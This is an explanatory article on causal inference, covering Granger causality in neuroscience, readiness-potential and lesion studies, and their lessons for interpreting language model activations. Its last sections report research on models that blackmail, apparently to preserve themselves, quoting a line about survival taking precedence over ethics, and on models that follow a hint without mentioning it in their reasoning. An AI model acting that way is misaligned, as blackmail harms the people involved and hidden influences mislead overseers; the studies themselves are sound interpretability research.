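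Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation, because the effects would then point to the parts that carry it out. Isolating one operation is hard in a brain, where even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement. Other areas may also take over the work of one that researchers have inactivated. Srinivasan and Stevens describe a redundant network that controls breathing in mammals and keeps its rhythm until it has lost a critical number of neurons. Removing one neuron from such a network may change nothing, even if that neuron normally contributes.

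Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison between chips and brains has limits. Neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors, and brains do far more in parallel. Still, the chip is smaller than most brains, fully recorded and much better understood, so it should have been easier to analyze.

### The Stokes and Purdon dispute

The debate over Granger causality in neuroscience intensified the same year, 2017, when Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a journal article with two objections to the way neuroscientists use it. Stokes had raised both in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, which Purdon advised.

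The first objection was about how F is calculated. Many researchers fit the forecasts with and without X separately, which can go wrong when the data include other series. Even if the full system depends on only three past steps, describing the series that remain after dropping X may take an unlimited number. Using too few steps biases the estimate, and using many makes it very noisy. When researchers calculate F separately for each frequency, as they often do with brain waves, the result can show false peaks or fall below zero, which a true value of F can't do.

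Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, reran the simulation and confirmed the problem, then removed it with an existing method that fits only the full model and derives the smaller forecast from it mathematically. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, got the same result and noted that such solutions existed before the thesis. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, conceded that fitting a single model solves the problem, but added that many analysts still fit two. The objection therefore no longer applies to anyone who uses the corrected method.

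The second objection was that F doesn't depend on the internal dynamics of the series that receives the influence. A simple example shows what this means. Let

$$Y_t = aY_{t-1} + X_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

where X is unpredictable with a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3. The forecast error has a variance of 4 without X and 3 with it, so F = ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whatever the value of *a*. But Y behaves very differently depending on *a*. If *a* is 0, Y jitters from step to step with a variance of 4. If *a* is 0.9, it makes long, slow swings with a variance of about 21.

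Stokes and Purdon argue that this makes F a poor tool for neuroscience, since researchers usually want to explain the activity they observe in the receiving area, such as a strong rhythm at a certain frequency. Faes and colleagues confirmed that F stays the same when the receiver's natural rhythm changes from 10 to 30 or 50 cycles per second, but they consider this reasonable because F reflects the share of the receiver's activity that comes from the sender. In the example above, switching off X would reduce the variance of Y by a quarter in both cases, from 4 to 3 or from about 21 to 16. F reflects this share correctly, but it doesn't show how large the swings are or why they are slow.

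Only the receiving neuron's dependence on its own past, *a*, drops out of F. The neuron's sensitivity to its input would be part of the coefficient on X, which does affect F. The equation is therefore consistent with Kispersky and colleagues' complaint that F mixes the synapse with the receiving neuron.

Barnett and colleagues reply that F measures "directed information flow". They say it doesn't measure mechanism, as Barrett and Barnett also said in 2013. They think researchers who want a mechanism should use something like dynamic causal modelling, which compares a small number of specific hypotheses about how a circuit produces the data. Stokes and Purdon accept the distinction in principle but doubt that readers will keep to it in practice, because people who read about information flowing from one area to another will tend to take it as a description of how the brain works.

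The second objection still stands as a warning about interpretation, although it doesn't show that F is mathematically faulty.

### Problems with brain recordings

Barnett and colleagues list other problems that remain even when Granger causality is calculated correctly, including noise, slow sampling and recordings that combine the activity of many neurons. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, has all three problems.

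Blood flow responds several seconds after neurons do, and the delay can differ between brain areas. Suppose area A activates area B after 0.1 seconds, and the blood signal peaks 6 seconds after the activity in A but only 5 seconds after the activity in B. The signal from B will then peak 0.9 seconds before the signal from A, even though A was active first.

This need not ruin a Granger analysis. If the blood response only smears the neural signal, without losing information, the full history of the smeared signal still contains the original, and F stays the same in theory. *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (2017), an earlier version of Barnett, Barrett and Seth's reply, cites work by Seth and others which found that Granger causality is robust to this filtering but not to the loss of samples. A typical scanner takes an image of the whole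 brain only every second or two. An influence that takes 0.1 seconds will usually start and finish between two images, so its direction is hard to recover.

Faster sampling helps only up to a point. In *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014) simulated two neurons, only one of which influenced the other. With a sample every half millisecond, F was about 80 times larger in the true direction than in the false one. But as they lengthened the interval, F in the true direction rose and fell repeatedly, almost vanishing at some intervals. They also warn that sampling too slowly can produce an apparent link where there is no influence.

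When they shortened the sampling interval instead, F shrank towards zero in proportion. A neuron barely changes over a very short step, so its own last value predicts the next one well and the other neuron can add little. This is one reason Shorten and colleagues express transfer entropy as a rate per unit of time. A raw value of F means little without the sampling interval.

Another pitfall, covered in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, is a difference in signal quality between recordings. A clean recording can help forecast a noisy one even when the influence runs the other way.

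## Brain signals that precede a choice: the readiness potential and parietal cortex

Researchers usually infer that a brain is preparing or deciding because activity starts to rise before the person or animal acts, which is simpler evidence than Granger causality. The best-known example is the readiness potential, a slow change in scalp voltage that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1965, and for decades most researchers took it as a sign that the brain was planning the movement.

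### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared the start of this potential with the moment when people become aware of wanting to move. Students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first lap, they flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The researchers told them to "let the urge to act appear on its own" rather than plan the movement. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge.

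Electrodes on the forearm registered the moment the muscle became active. The readiness potential is hard to measure in a single trial, so the researchers aligned the recordings from 40 trials to this moment and averaged them. Each recording began 1.4 seconds before the muscle became active. Five students gave usable data.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Potential begins, in series with some pre-planned movements | 1,025 ms |
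| Potential begins, in most series with only spontaneous movements | 535 ms |
| Student feels the urge to move | 204 ms |
| Student feels that the movement is happening | 86 ms |

In five more spontaneous series the potential began later, at about 270 ms, but in nearly every series it came before the reported urge.

In the last row of the table, the students reported feeling themselves move before their muscles were active, so their reports were evidently a little early. To estimate this error, the researchers gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random times, which the students also reported about 47 ms too early. Correcting for the error moves the urge to about 150 ms before the movement, which lengthens the gap between the potential and the urge.

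Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. Many people went further and concluded that the brain had already decided, and that the feeling of deciding was added afterwards. Libet himself thought that people could still veto the movement. (Probes can also read some decisions of language models before the models write out their reasoning, which invites the same conclusion.)

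The students had agreed to move before the spot started to circle. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, points out that they had therefore already made a conscious decision to act, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This is a fair point about what the students intended, but it does not explain what function the half second of rising activity served.

### How noise can look like preparation

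Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the rise comes from the way researchers select and average the data. In their model, a single number *x* stands for how close the brain is to moving. At each small time step Δt it changes by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

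where ξ is random noise. The model works as follows:

1. Someone who has agreed to move at some point is under a mild, constant pressure to do so. This is *I*, which they set to 0.11.
2. Activity also leaks away in proportion to its level, at a rate *k* of 0.5 per second. Pressure and leak balance when *x* is 0.11/0.5 = 0.22.
3. Noise, with *c* set to 0.1, pushes *x* above and below this level, typically by about 0.1. The leak is slow and takes about 1.4 seconds to halve a deviation, so *x* wanders in long swings.
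4. The person moves when *x* first reaches a threshold of 0.298. Pressure alone would never take it that far, so the exact moment depends on the noise.
5. The researcher cuts out the seconds before each crossing, lines them up at the crossing and averages them.

The average rises smoothly towards the threshold because step 5 keeps only stretches of noise that ended high. Equally long upward swings that turned back before the threshold aren't aligned to any event, so they don't appear as a rise in the average.

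A game with a coin shows the effect exactly. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second, and a display shows how many of the last three tosses were heads. Whenever it shows 3, a bell rings. Averaged over all the times the bell rings, the display looks like this:

| Tosses before the bell | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the display | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

When the bell rings, the last three tosses must all have been heads. One toss earlier, the display covered two of those heads and one ordinary toss, which is heads half the time, so it showed an average of 2.5 heads. Two tosses earlier, it covered one of those heads and two ordinary tosses, for an average of 2. Before that, it covered only ordinary tosses, for an average of 1.5. The average therefore climbs steadily for three seconds, even though the coin was fair. With a display that covered ten tosses,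 the climb would last ten seconds.

The climb also barely helps predict the bell. When the display shows 2, the bell rings on the next toss one time in six, only slightly more often than the one in eight for any toss. Averaging the display around randomly chosen moments would give a flat line at 1.5.

The number on the display causes the bell to ring, so forcing it to 3 would ring the bell. This intervention would confirm that the build-up has a causal role, even though no toss was made in order to ring the bell. Schurger and colleagues similarly say that, in their model of the brain, the fluctuations help to trigger the movement but aren't directed at producing it.

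### Evidence for and against the threshold model

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, who pressed a button. They chose the pressure, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before pressing, without using the brain recordings. With the same values, the model's averaged output closely matched the shape of the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press (r² = 0.96). They suggest that the brain commits to moving only when *x* crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the press. Participants reported the urge to move 152 ms before the press on average, so on this account there is no long gap between the decision and the awareness of it.

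They also tested a new prediction, that a constantly fluctuating signal should sometimes be close to the threshold even when nobody is about to move. In a second experiment, people had to press the button as soon as they heard a click, which came at random times. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with the fastest third of responses than on trials with the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict it. The researchers excluded the few trials in which someone was about to move anyway, and fast responses did not come later in the trial than slow ones. This is good evidence that such fluctuations affect how quickly people move. However, the researchers controlled the timing of the click, not the level of the signal, and they acknowledge that they had not proved that the readiness potential consists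 of spontaneous fluctuations.

Later work has weakened some of the evidence for the model. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, reran it and found that 52.7% of the simulated movements came within the first 5 seconds, while the constant pressure was still pushing *x* upwards. Noise determines the exact moment of movement, but the pressure brings *x* most of the way to the threshold. When they set the pressure to zero and lowered the threshold, the waiting times no longer looked like people's, but the averaged build-up kept its usual shape. The match to the readiness potential is thus weaker evidence than it seems, since quite different versions of the model produce a similar curve. A model with no noise during the build-up, in which the signal rises in a straight line at a different speed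 on each trial, can also account for the data.

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, measured how much the signal varied from trial to trial. Participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped only when told to. The recordings became more alike before a skip that participants chose to make than before one they were told to make, as if a consistent process of preparation were under way. The threshold model could reproduce this only by also assuming that the noise shrinks before a self-initiated action. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential*, revised the model differently, giving it noise that is correlated over time. He reported that the potential was larger when people had waited less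 before moving, but a later experiment did not find this difference.

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of whether the early potential reflects an intention. People pressed a key whenever they wanted after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded at a random moment, and they had to hold back the movement and say whether they had already been preparing it. Earlier studies of this kind had found a build-up before the tone when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues found no more build-up when people answered yes than when they answered no. The data from their 20 participants were about 11 times more likely if the two cases were the same than if they differed.

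Sometimes the tone came too late and people pressed the key anyway. These trials did show a build-up, and when the researchers mixed them with the "yes" trials, the difference between "yes" and "no" came back. The build-up in earlier studies may therefore have come from a minority of trials in which people could no longer stop the movement.

In simulations, both the traditional account, in which an unconscious decision starts the rise, and the version with straight-line rises wrongly predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" trials. Simulations with wandering noise fitted the results, but only if they assumed that people based their answers on where the signal went just *after* the tone. The support for the threshold model therefore depends on this assumption about how people answer the question.

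A rise in the average signal before a movement doesn't show that the brain decided when the rise began, because averaging only recordings that end in a movement can produce the rise by itself. It is less certain that this explains the rise seen in people. None of these experiments raised or lowered the slow signal to see whether the movement came earlier or later.

A researcher who aligned an agent's activation trajectories at the moment it cheats, then averaged the activations leading up to that moment, would face the same problem. If a signal drifts slowly and the agent is more likely to cheat when it is high, the average will rise before the cheating even if nothing in the rise represents cheating. The remedy is to look at every occasion when the signal rose that far, including those when the agent didn't cheat. Schurger and colleagues note that selecting data this way also affects classifiers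 trained to tell whether a piece of recording came from early or late in the run-up to a movement. For the same reason, they expect devices designed to detect an intention to move from slow brain signals to give many false alarms.

### A threshold in the monkey's brain

Researchers can test the idea of a threshold more directly in monkeys, because they can record many neurons at once and silence some of them. In the usual task, a monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the others move at random. The monkey reports the overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

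Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain, gradually fire faster when the monkey is going to choose the target they respond to. Their firing rises more steeply when the motion is clearer. Many neuroscientists therefore think that LIP adds up the evidence for each choice, or at least reflects the sum. Average firing in the superior colliculus, a deeper structure that receives signals from LIP and helps to move the eyes, rises in a very similar way.

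Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded LIP and the colliculus at the same time in two monkeys and found that averaging across trials had given the two areas the same smooth curve, even though they behaved differently. On single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down on its way to a decision, while the colliculus fired in sudden bursts, usually just before the eyes moved. On about 10% of trials, the colliculus also produced smaller bursts without an eye movement, which disappear from the averages because they come at a different time on each trial.

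The researchers suspected that the colliculus ends the decision once activity in LIP is high enough. To test this, they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the colliculus on one side. If this raised the threshold for looking at the target on the affected side, the monkeys should choose that target less often, take longer to choose it, and judge the motion more accurately because they would gather more evidence before deciding. All three happened. Activity in LIP also rose for longer and was about 28% higher just before the decision ended. The gain in accuracy is the strongest evidence of a higher threshold, because a drug that only impaired eye movements would be unlikely to make the monkeys better at the task.

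### Silencing the better predictor

If LIP supplies the build-up that ends a decision, silencing it should badly impair decisions. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in two monkeys by silencing LIP and, for comparison, the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion.

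They first measured how well single neurons predicted the monkey's choices across trials with exactly the same stimulus, a grid of small drifting patterns that replaced the dots. The usual measure is choice probability, which is how often a neuron fires more on a trial that ended in its preferred choice than on a trial that ended in the other choice. Guessing would score 0.5. Choice probability averaged 0.54 for neurons in MT and 0.70 for neurons in LIP.

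They then silenced each area with muscimol and checked with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the motion by 68.5%. Their performance recovered when the pattern moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug had not just made them drowsy. Over 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by a statistically insignificant 3.7% and did not shift the monkeys' choices towards either side.

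The drug did have an effect in LIP. In a separate task, monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. After the injection, they chose the target on the affected side less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. So the failure to find an effect on motion judgements can't be explained by the drug failing to silence LIP.

So LIP predicted the choice better than MT did, but seemed not to be needed for it. Katz and colleagues suggested that the signals in LIP might come from feedback after other areas had formed the decision, or from long training. The weak correlation in MT is also unsurprising, because if a choice depends on thousands of neurons, each one can contribute to it and still predict it poorly.

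Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other brain areas had compensated for LIP. Performance did not start badly and then improve, either within a session or across sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, to make it harder for LIP in the other half of the brain to compensate, and again found no clear effect. They accepted that other areas might still have compensated too quickly to detect.

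### A deficit that wears off

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP. They first mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey prepares an eye movement, and found them over a region 6 to 10 mm long. They then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier studies had.

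Two of the four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers used muscimol to quiet neurons in three of the monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor, which let them quiet those neurons with another drug.

In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear effect, they at first chose correctly only about 60% of the time when that target was the correct one, compared with 80–100% when the other target was. The bias usually shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions on other days. The fourth monkey showed no such change, but its drug dose varied between sessions, which could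 have hidden one.

The electrodes showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so they had not recovered. Two of the monkeys also still preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the sessions. Other parts of the brain had apparently learned to make up for the silenced neurons in the decision task, but not in every task. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which parts these were, but suggest neurons elsewhere in LIP, LIP in the other half of the brain, or frontal areas with similar activity.

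This may partly explain the earlier null result. A typical session in Katz and colleagues' experiment lasted about 400 trials, so averaging over the session would dilute a bias that fades within a few hundred. But they also tracked performance over time, in some sessions while the drug was going in, and saw no early bias. The smaller volume of tissue they silenced may matter more, because the remaining neurons could have taken over almost at once. Jeurissen and colleagues add that the drifting patterns in the earlier task may have been so easy to see that monkeys had little reason to add up evidence over time.

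The monkeys became biased against one side, but they did not consistently become worse at telling the stimuli apart. This fits the idea that LIP carries accumulated evidence, because LIP in the other half of the brain was still working and represents the evidence for both choices. But the bias would also appear if LIP only made one side seem more attractive. The experiment shows that LIP normally influences these decisions, but not that it computes them.

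A part of a system may normally contribute even if the system can manage without it, as with the network that controls breathing. Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity". Neural networks can compensate too, so ablating part of a language model may change nothing even if that part normally contributes. A null result is more convincing if the researcher has silenced most of the relevant parts and measured behaviour from the first trial. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit the silenced area with a role in the behaviour, when the impairment arose because a distant area lost its usual input.

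### Two signals in the same place

Silencing neurons can also help separate the predictive signals within one area. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, did this in MT and in V4, an area that responds to shapes. The researchers recorded from MT while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and from V4 while two others matched patterns.

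The method relies on local field potentials, the combined electrical activity around an electrode. Part of this activity comes from signals arriving from elsewhere, so it continues even when muscimol stops the local neurons from firing. If the activity in the silenced area still predicts the monkey's choice, local firing can't explain why, because the neurons there are no longer sending signals to the rest of the brain.

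Hou and colleagues measured choice probability from 50 to 250 ms after the stimulus appeared, long before the monkeys could respond. They compared trials of matched difficulty, because silencing either area made the monkeys worse at the task associated with that area.

| Frequency of the signal | Choice probability before silencing | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 cycles per second | 0.521 | 0.501 |
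| 30–70 cycles per second | 0.526 | 0.521 |

Before the injection, the two signals predicted choices about equally well and at the same time. Afterwards, the faster signal predicted choices no better than chance, while the slower one had barely changed. Even slower activity, at 5–30 cycles per second, partly reflected whether the monkey had succeeded on the previous trial.

These choice probabilities are all small, and the slower signal's survival supports a firmer conclusion than the faster signal's loss. Its survival shows that the slower signal can predict the choice without local neurons, presumably because it shares a source with the choice. In an undamaged brain, input from that source might still influence those neurons and, through them, the decision. The loss of the faster signal is what one would expect if it helped cause the choice, and Hou and colleagues interpret it that way.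 But fast activity closely follows local firing, so silencing the neurons would probably have removed the signal whether or not it affected the decision.

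## What changes when the series come from a language model

A researcher who studies a language model can keep a copy of all the text given to the model, whereas economists never had a full record of what the central bank knew, and neuroscientists can't record every signal that reaches a monkey's brain. This complete record makes hidden common causes much easier to deal with. It also means that past activations can never improve a forecast that already makes perfect use of the text.

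### Three orderings called time

Researchers use "time" to mean different orderings in a language model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), for example, measures how far the activations move from one token to the next within a layer and, separately, from one layer to the next at the same token. Agents add a third ordering, the sequence of their steps. Influence travels differently along each ordering.

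Information passes from layer to layer through the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so later layers can use earlier layers' results.

Influence travels only forward along token positions, through attention, which lets a layer draw on the streams at earlier positions. In the causal graph that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes, no activation causes one at an earlier position. Influence can't run directly from a higher layer to a lower one either. What layer 20 adds to the stream at one token is available to layer 21 and above at the next token. It can reach layer 10 there only by changing which token the model writes, because the new token passes through all the layers. This can't happen when the model is reading text that somebody else wrote. So if a signal in layer 20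 predicts a signal in layer 10 one token later in such a text, the first signal can't have caused the second.

At each step, an agent's model normally receives information from earlier steps as text, which includes its own reasoning and actions and the results that tools returned. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested the effect of shortening an agent's past reasoning while leaving the latest result unchanged. Across 174 pairs of runs, the agent's reasoning was shorter by a median of 20% on the next turn and 38% on the turns after that. The 38% figure includes the effects of everything the agent wrote and did differently because of the change.

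*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more drastic swap, which combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the reasoning's original action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original action only 0.13 to 0.17. Even the first tenth of the reasoning outweighed the prompt. However, the reasoning may describe the situation it came from, and the model may have taken it as a newer account of the facts.

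### Why past activations add nothing to the full text

A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps its weights fixed while it runs. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, its activations at any position then depend only on the tokens up to that position. If $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the text so far, the activations at position *t* are

$$A_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

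and the weights determine *f*. Now let *Z* be anything that happens later, such as the next token, a later activation or a decision to cheat. The text already determines the past activations, so they can't add anything to it:

$$P(Z \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\ A_1, \dots, A_t) = P(Z \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In the same way, a forecast that already uses a price in dollars does not improve when it is given the same price in cents. In Granger's terms, F from any activation to any later event is 0 once both forecasts make full use of the text.

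Language models run faster by storing some results from earlier positions in a cache instead of computing them again. The text determines everything in the cache, so the cache is not a separate memory. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models and made them recompute everything. When the models always picked the most likely token, all six wrote exactly the same 30 tokens as they had with the cache.

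Real forecasters, however, don't make full use of the text. The text of an arithmetic problem determines the answer, but a simple regression on the words won't find it. A language model may have computed the answer by the end of the problem, and a probe could then read it from the activations. Because activations can contain results the model has already computed from the text, they may improve on a text baseline in practice, even if the model never uses what the probe reads.

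Any part of the text that a forecast leaves out can be a hidden common cause. Suppose a tool returns the message "permission denied". A signal related to caution rises while the model reads the message, and fifty tokens later a signal related to asking the user for help rises too. The first signal predicts the second, but the message may have caused both.

The text can even reflect an influence that is not mentioned in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They selected cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from different points in that reasoning, 100 times from each point. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model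 chose the hinted answer. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning, none of which looked suspicious alone. A forecast based on a reader's summary of the reasoning would miss this bias, so an activation that reflected it would seem to add new information.

Activations also determine the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all possible weights, any two different texts produce different final activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no exception, although coarse rounding of the numbers can break the guarantee. If Y is this full activation vector, its last value in principle contains the whole text so far. That value is therefore enough for an ideal forecast, and no other activation in the model can Granger-cause Y. A positive F means that the researcher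 kept only part of the vector, such as the output of a probe, or that the forecasting method couldn't extract everything in it.

This affects how to read measurements like those in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025). Its theory concerns how much each new activation adds to the information about the right answer in earlier ones, which is close to Granger's comparison. The paper reports peaks of information at certain "thinking tokens". But if a problem has only one right answer, the activation at the end of the problem already contains that answer in principle. The peaks are probably where the answer becomes easier to extract, since information about it must have entered the activations earlier.

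The argument has exceptions. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this order can depend on how many requests a server is processing at once, so the same text can produce slightly different activations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can decide which one the model writes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a Thinking Machines test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A recording of the activations would contain this noise, which is absent from the text, so it could slightly improve a forecast. But the noise comes from the load on the server and has nothing to do with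 a plan.

A model that carried something other than text from one step to the next, such as stored vectors or changes to its weights, would be a more serious exception, because its past activations could contain information that the text lacks. "The text" has to mean everything the model has read during the run, including steps that the agent program has since deleted or shortened.

Activations do affect the next token, since earlier text can influence it only through them. But an activation never varies while the text stays the same, so recorded data can't separate its effect from the effect of the text. The thermostat example had the same problem, because fuel use never varied at a given outdoor temperature. An intervention solves this problem by changing the activation while leaving the text alone.

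To learn which content in the residual stream matters, and how much, a researcher still has to choose a small part of it to change. When Qasim and colleagues copied the whole stream from one task into a run on another, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the first task, whichever layer they used. The design of a transformer implies this match, since the later layers have no other input, so the match doesn't show which content mattered.

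### Two signals and a hard task

A small calculation shows how easily a false link can appear. Suppose that an agent works on many tasks, and that their difficulty, D, has a variance of 1. Two signals in the activations both reflect the difficulty, with fresh noise at every step:

$$P_t = D + \text{noise}, \qquad Q_t = D + \text{noise}$$

Neither signal affects the other. D stays the same throughout a task, unlike the hidden series H in the earlier example, which took a new value at every step. Q's own past therefore helps somewhat to forecast Q.

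Suppose both noise terms have a variance of 1, and the uncertainty about D is also 1 before the forecaster sees any signals. The last value of Q is a noisy reading of D and cuts the uncertainty to 1/2. The next value of Q has its own noise, so the error variance in forecasting it is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. The last value of P is a second reading of D, which cuts the uncertainty to 1/3 and the error variance to 1.333. F from P to Q is therefore ln(1.5/1.333), or 0.118, and the same calculation gives 0.118 from Q to P. Setting P to another value would not change Q, but a researcher who saw these results might well conclude that the two signals influence each other.

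If the noise variance in P drops to 0.25 and Q stays the same, one reading of P becomes as informative as four readings of Q.

| Link | Known difficulty? | Error variance without the other signal | Error variance with it | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | no | 1.5 | 1.167 | 0.251 |
| Q to P | no | 0.45 | 0.417 | 0.077 |
| P to Q | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q to P | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

F is now more than three times as large from P to Q as from Q to P, so P looks like the driver, but only because it is the less noisy signal. With activations, a researcher could create this difference in noise by accident. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging P over four tokens while reading Q from one would reduce the noise variance in P from 1 to 0.25. Training a better probe for one signal than for the other could have a similar effect.

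Both links disappear when the forecasts include D, because only noise then causes errors. A rough measure of difficulty only weakens them. In the version with equal noise, a difficulty rating with a noise variance of 1 reduces F from 0.118 to 0.065. Using the last ten values of each signal instead of one reduces F to 0.040, because Q's own past then gives a fairly good estimate of D. This works only while D stays constant. If a task gets harder or easier along the way, older values become outdated and P will keep improving the forecasts of Q.

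### Rerunning the model from the same point

Language models also provide a source of randomness that researchers understand completely. At each position, the model gives every token a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a researcher goes back to one point in a run and generates the next sentence many times, everything before it is identical, so chance alone decides which sentence comes next. If runs that continue with one sentence end differently on average from runs that continue with another, the choice of sentence caused the difference. Drug trials use the same reasoning, with chance deciding who gets the drug.

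*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) gives a matching definition for agents. The effect of taking action *a′* at step *t* instead of action *a* is

$$\theta_t(a, a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{A_t = a'} - Y_{A_t = a} \mid \tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

where Y is the final outcome and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ is everything that happened before the step. Nothing after the step belongs in the condition. A judge who reads the whole run before rating a step also takes later actions and the outcome into account, and the step may have changed these, so the rating is a biased estimate of the effect.

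In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model that writes out long reasoning before answering. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. They then compared the final answers, counting only the runs in the second group whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original.

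Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues also interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. By this simpler measure, calculations mattered most. The two results are compatible, because a calculation changes the model's immediate answer, but an earlier sentence may already have committed the model to doing that calculation. A probe that detects when the answer becomes readable could similarly mislead a researcher by pointing to the calculation rather than the plan that led to it.

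This is good causal evidence that written plans matter. It can't show whether the model had a plan in its activations before it wrote one down, because every rerun starts from the same activations.

Macar and colleagues used the method on a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Removing a sentence once was often not enough, because the model would express the same idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out. Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually took no more than four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Anyone who read the transcripts would probably have taken the remarks about survival as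 the motive.

In the same experiments, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other runs had little effect. When they instead generated many continuations and chose one with the right meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. The models seem to have ignored or overridden text that didn't fit what they had been writing. Steering could similarly understate an effect if it pushes the activations into a state that the model would never reach by itself.

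Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps to show how resampling can go wrong. The second step is a coin toss that gives 0 or 1, the fourth step copies it 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two. The first and third steps are coin tosses that affect nothing. Suppose the outcome of one run is 1. Rerunning the chain many times from either the first or the second step gives an average outcome of 0.5. Both averages differ from the original outcome by the same amount, so the first step seems to matter as much as the second.

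The comparison fails because rerunning the chain from any step also regenerates everything after it. Comparing two sets of reruns, as Bogdan and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The average outcome is 0.95 in runs with the second step held at 1 and 0.05 in runs with it held at 0. Changing the first step makes no difference.

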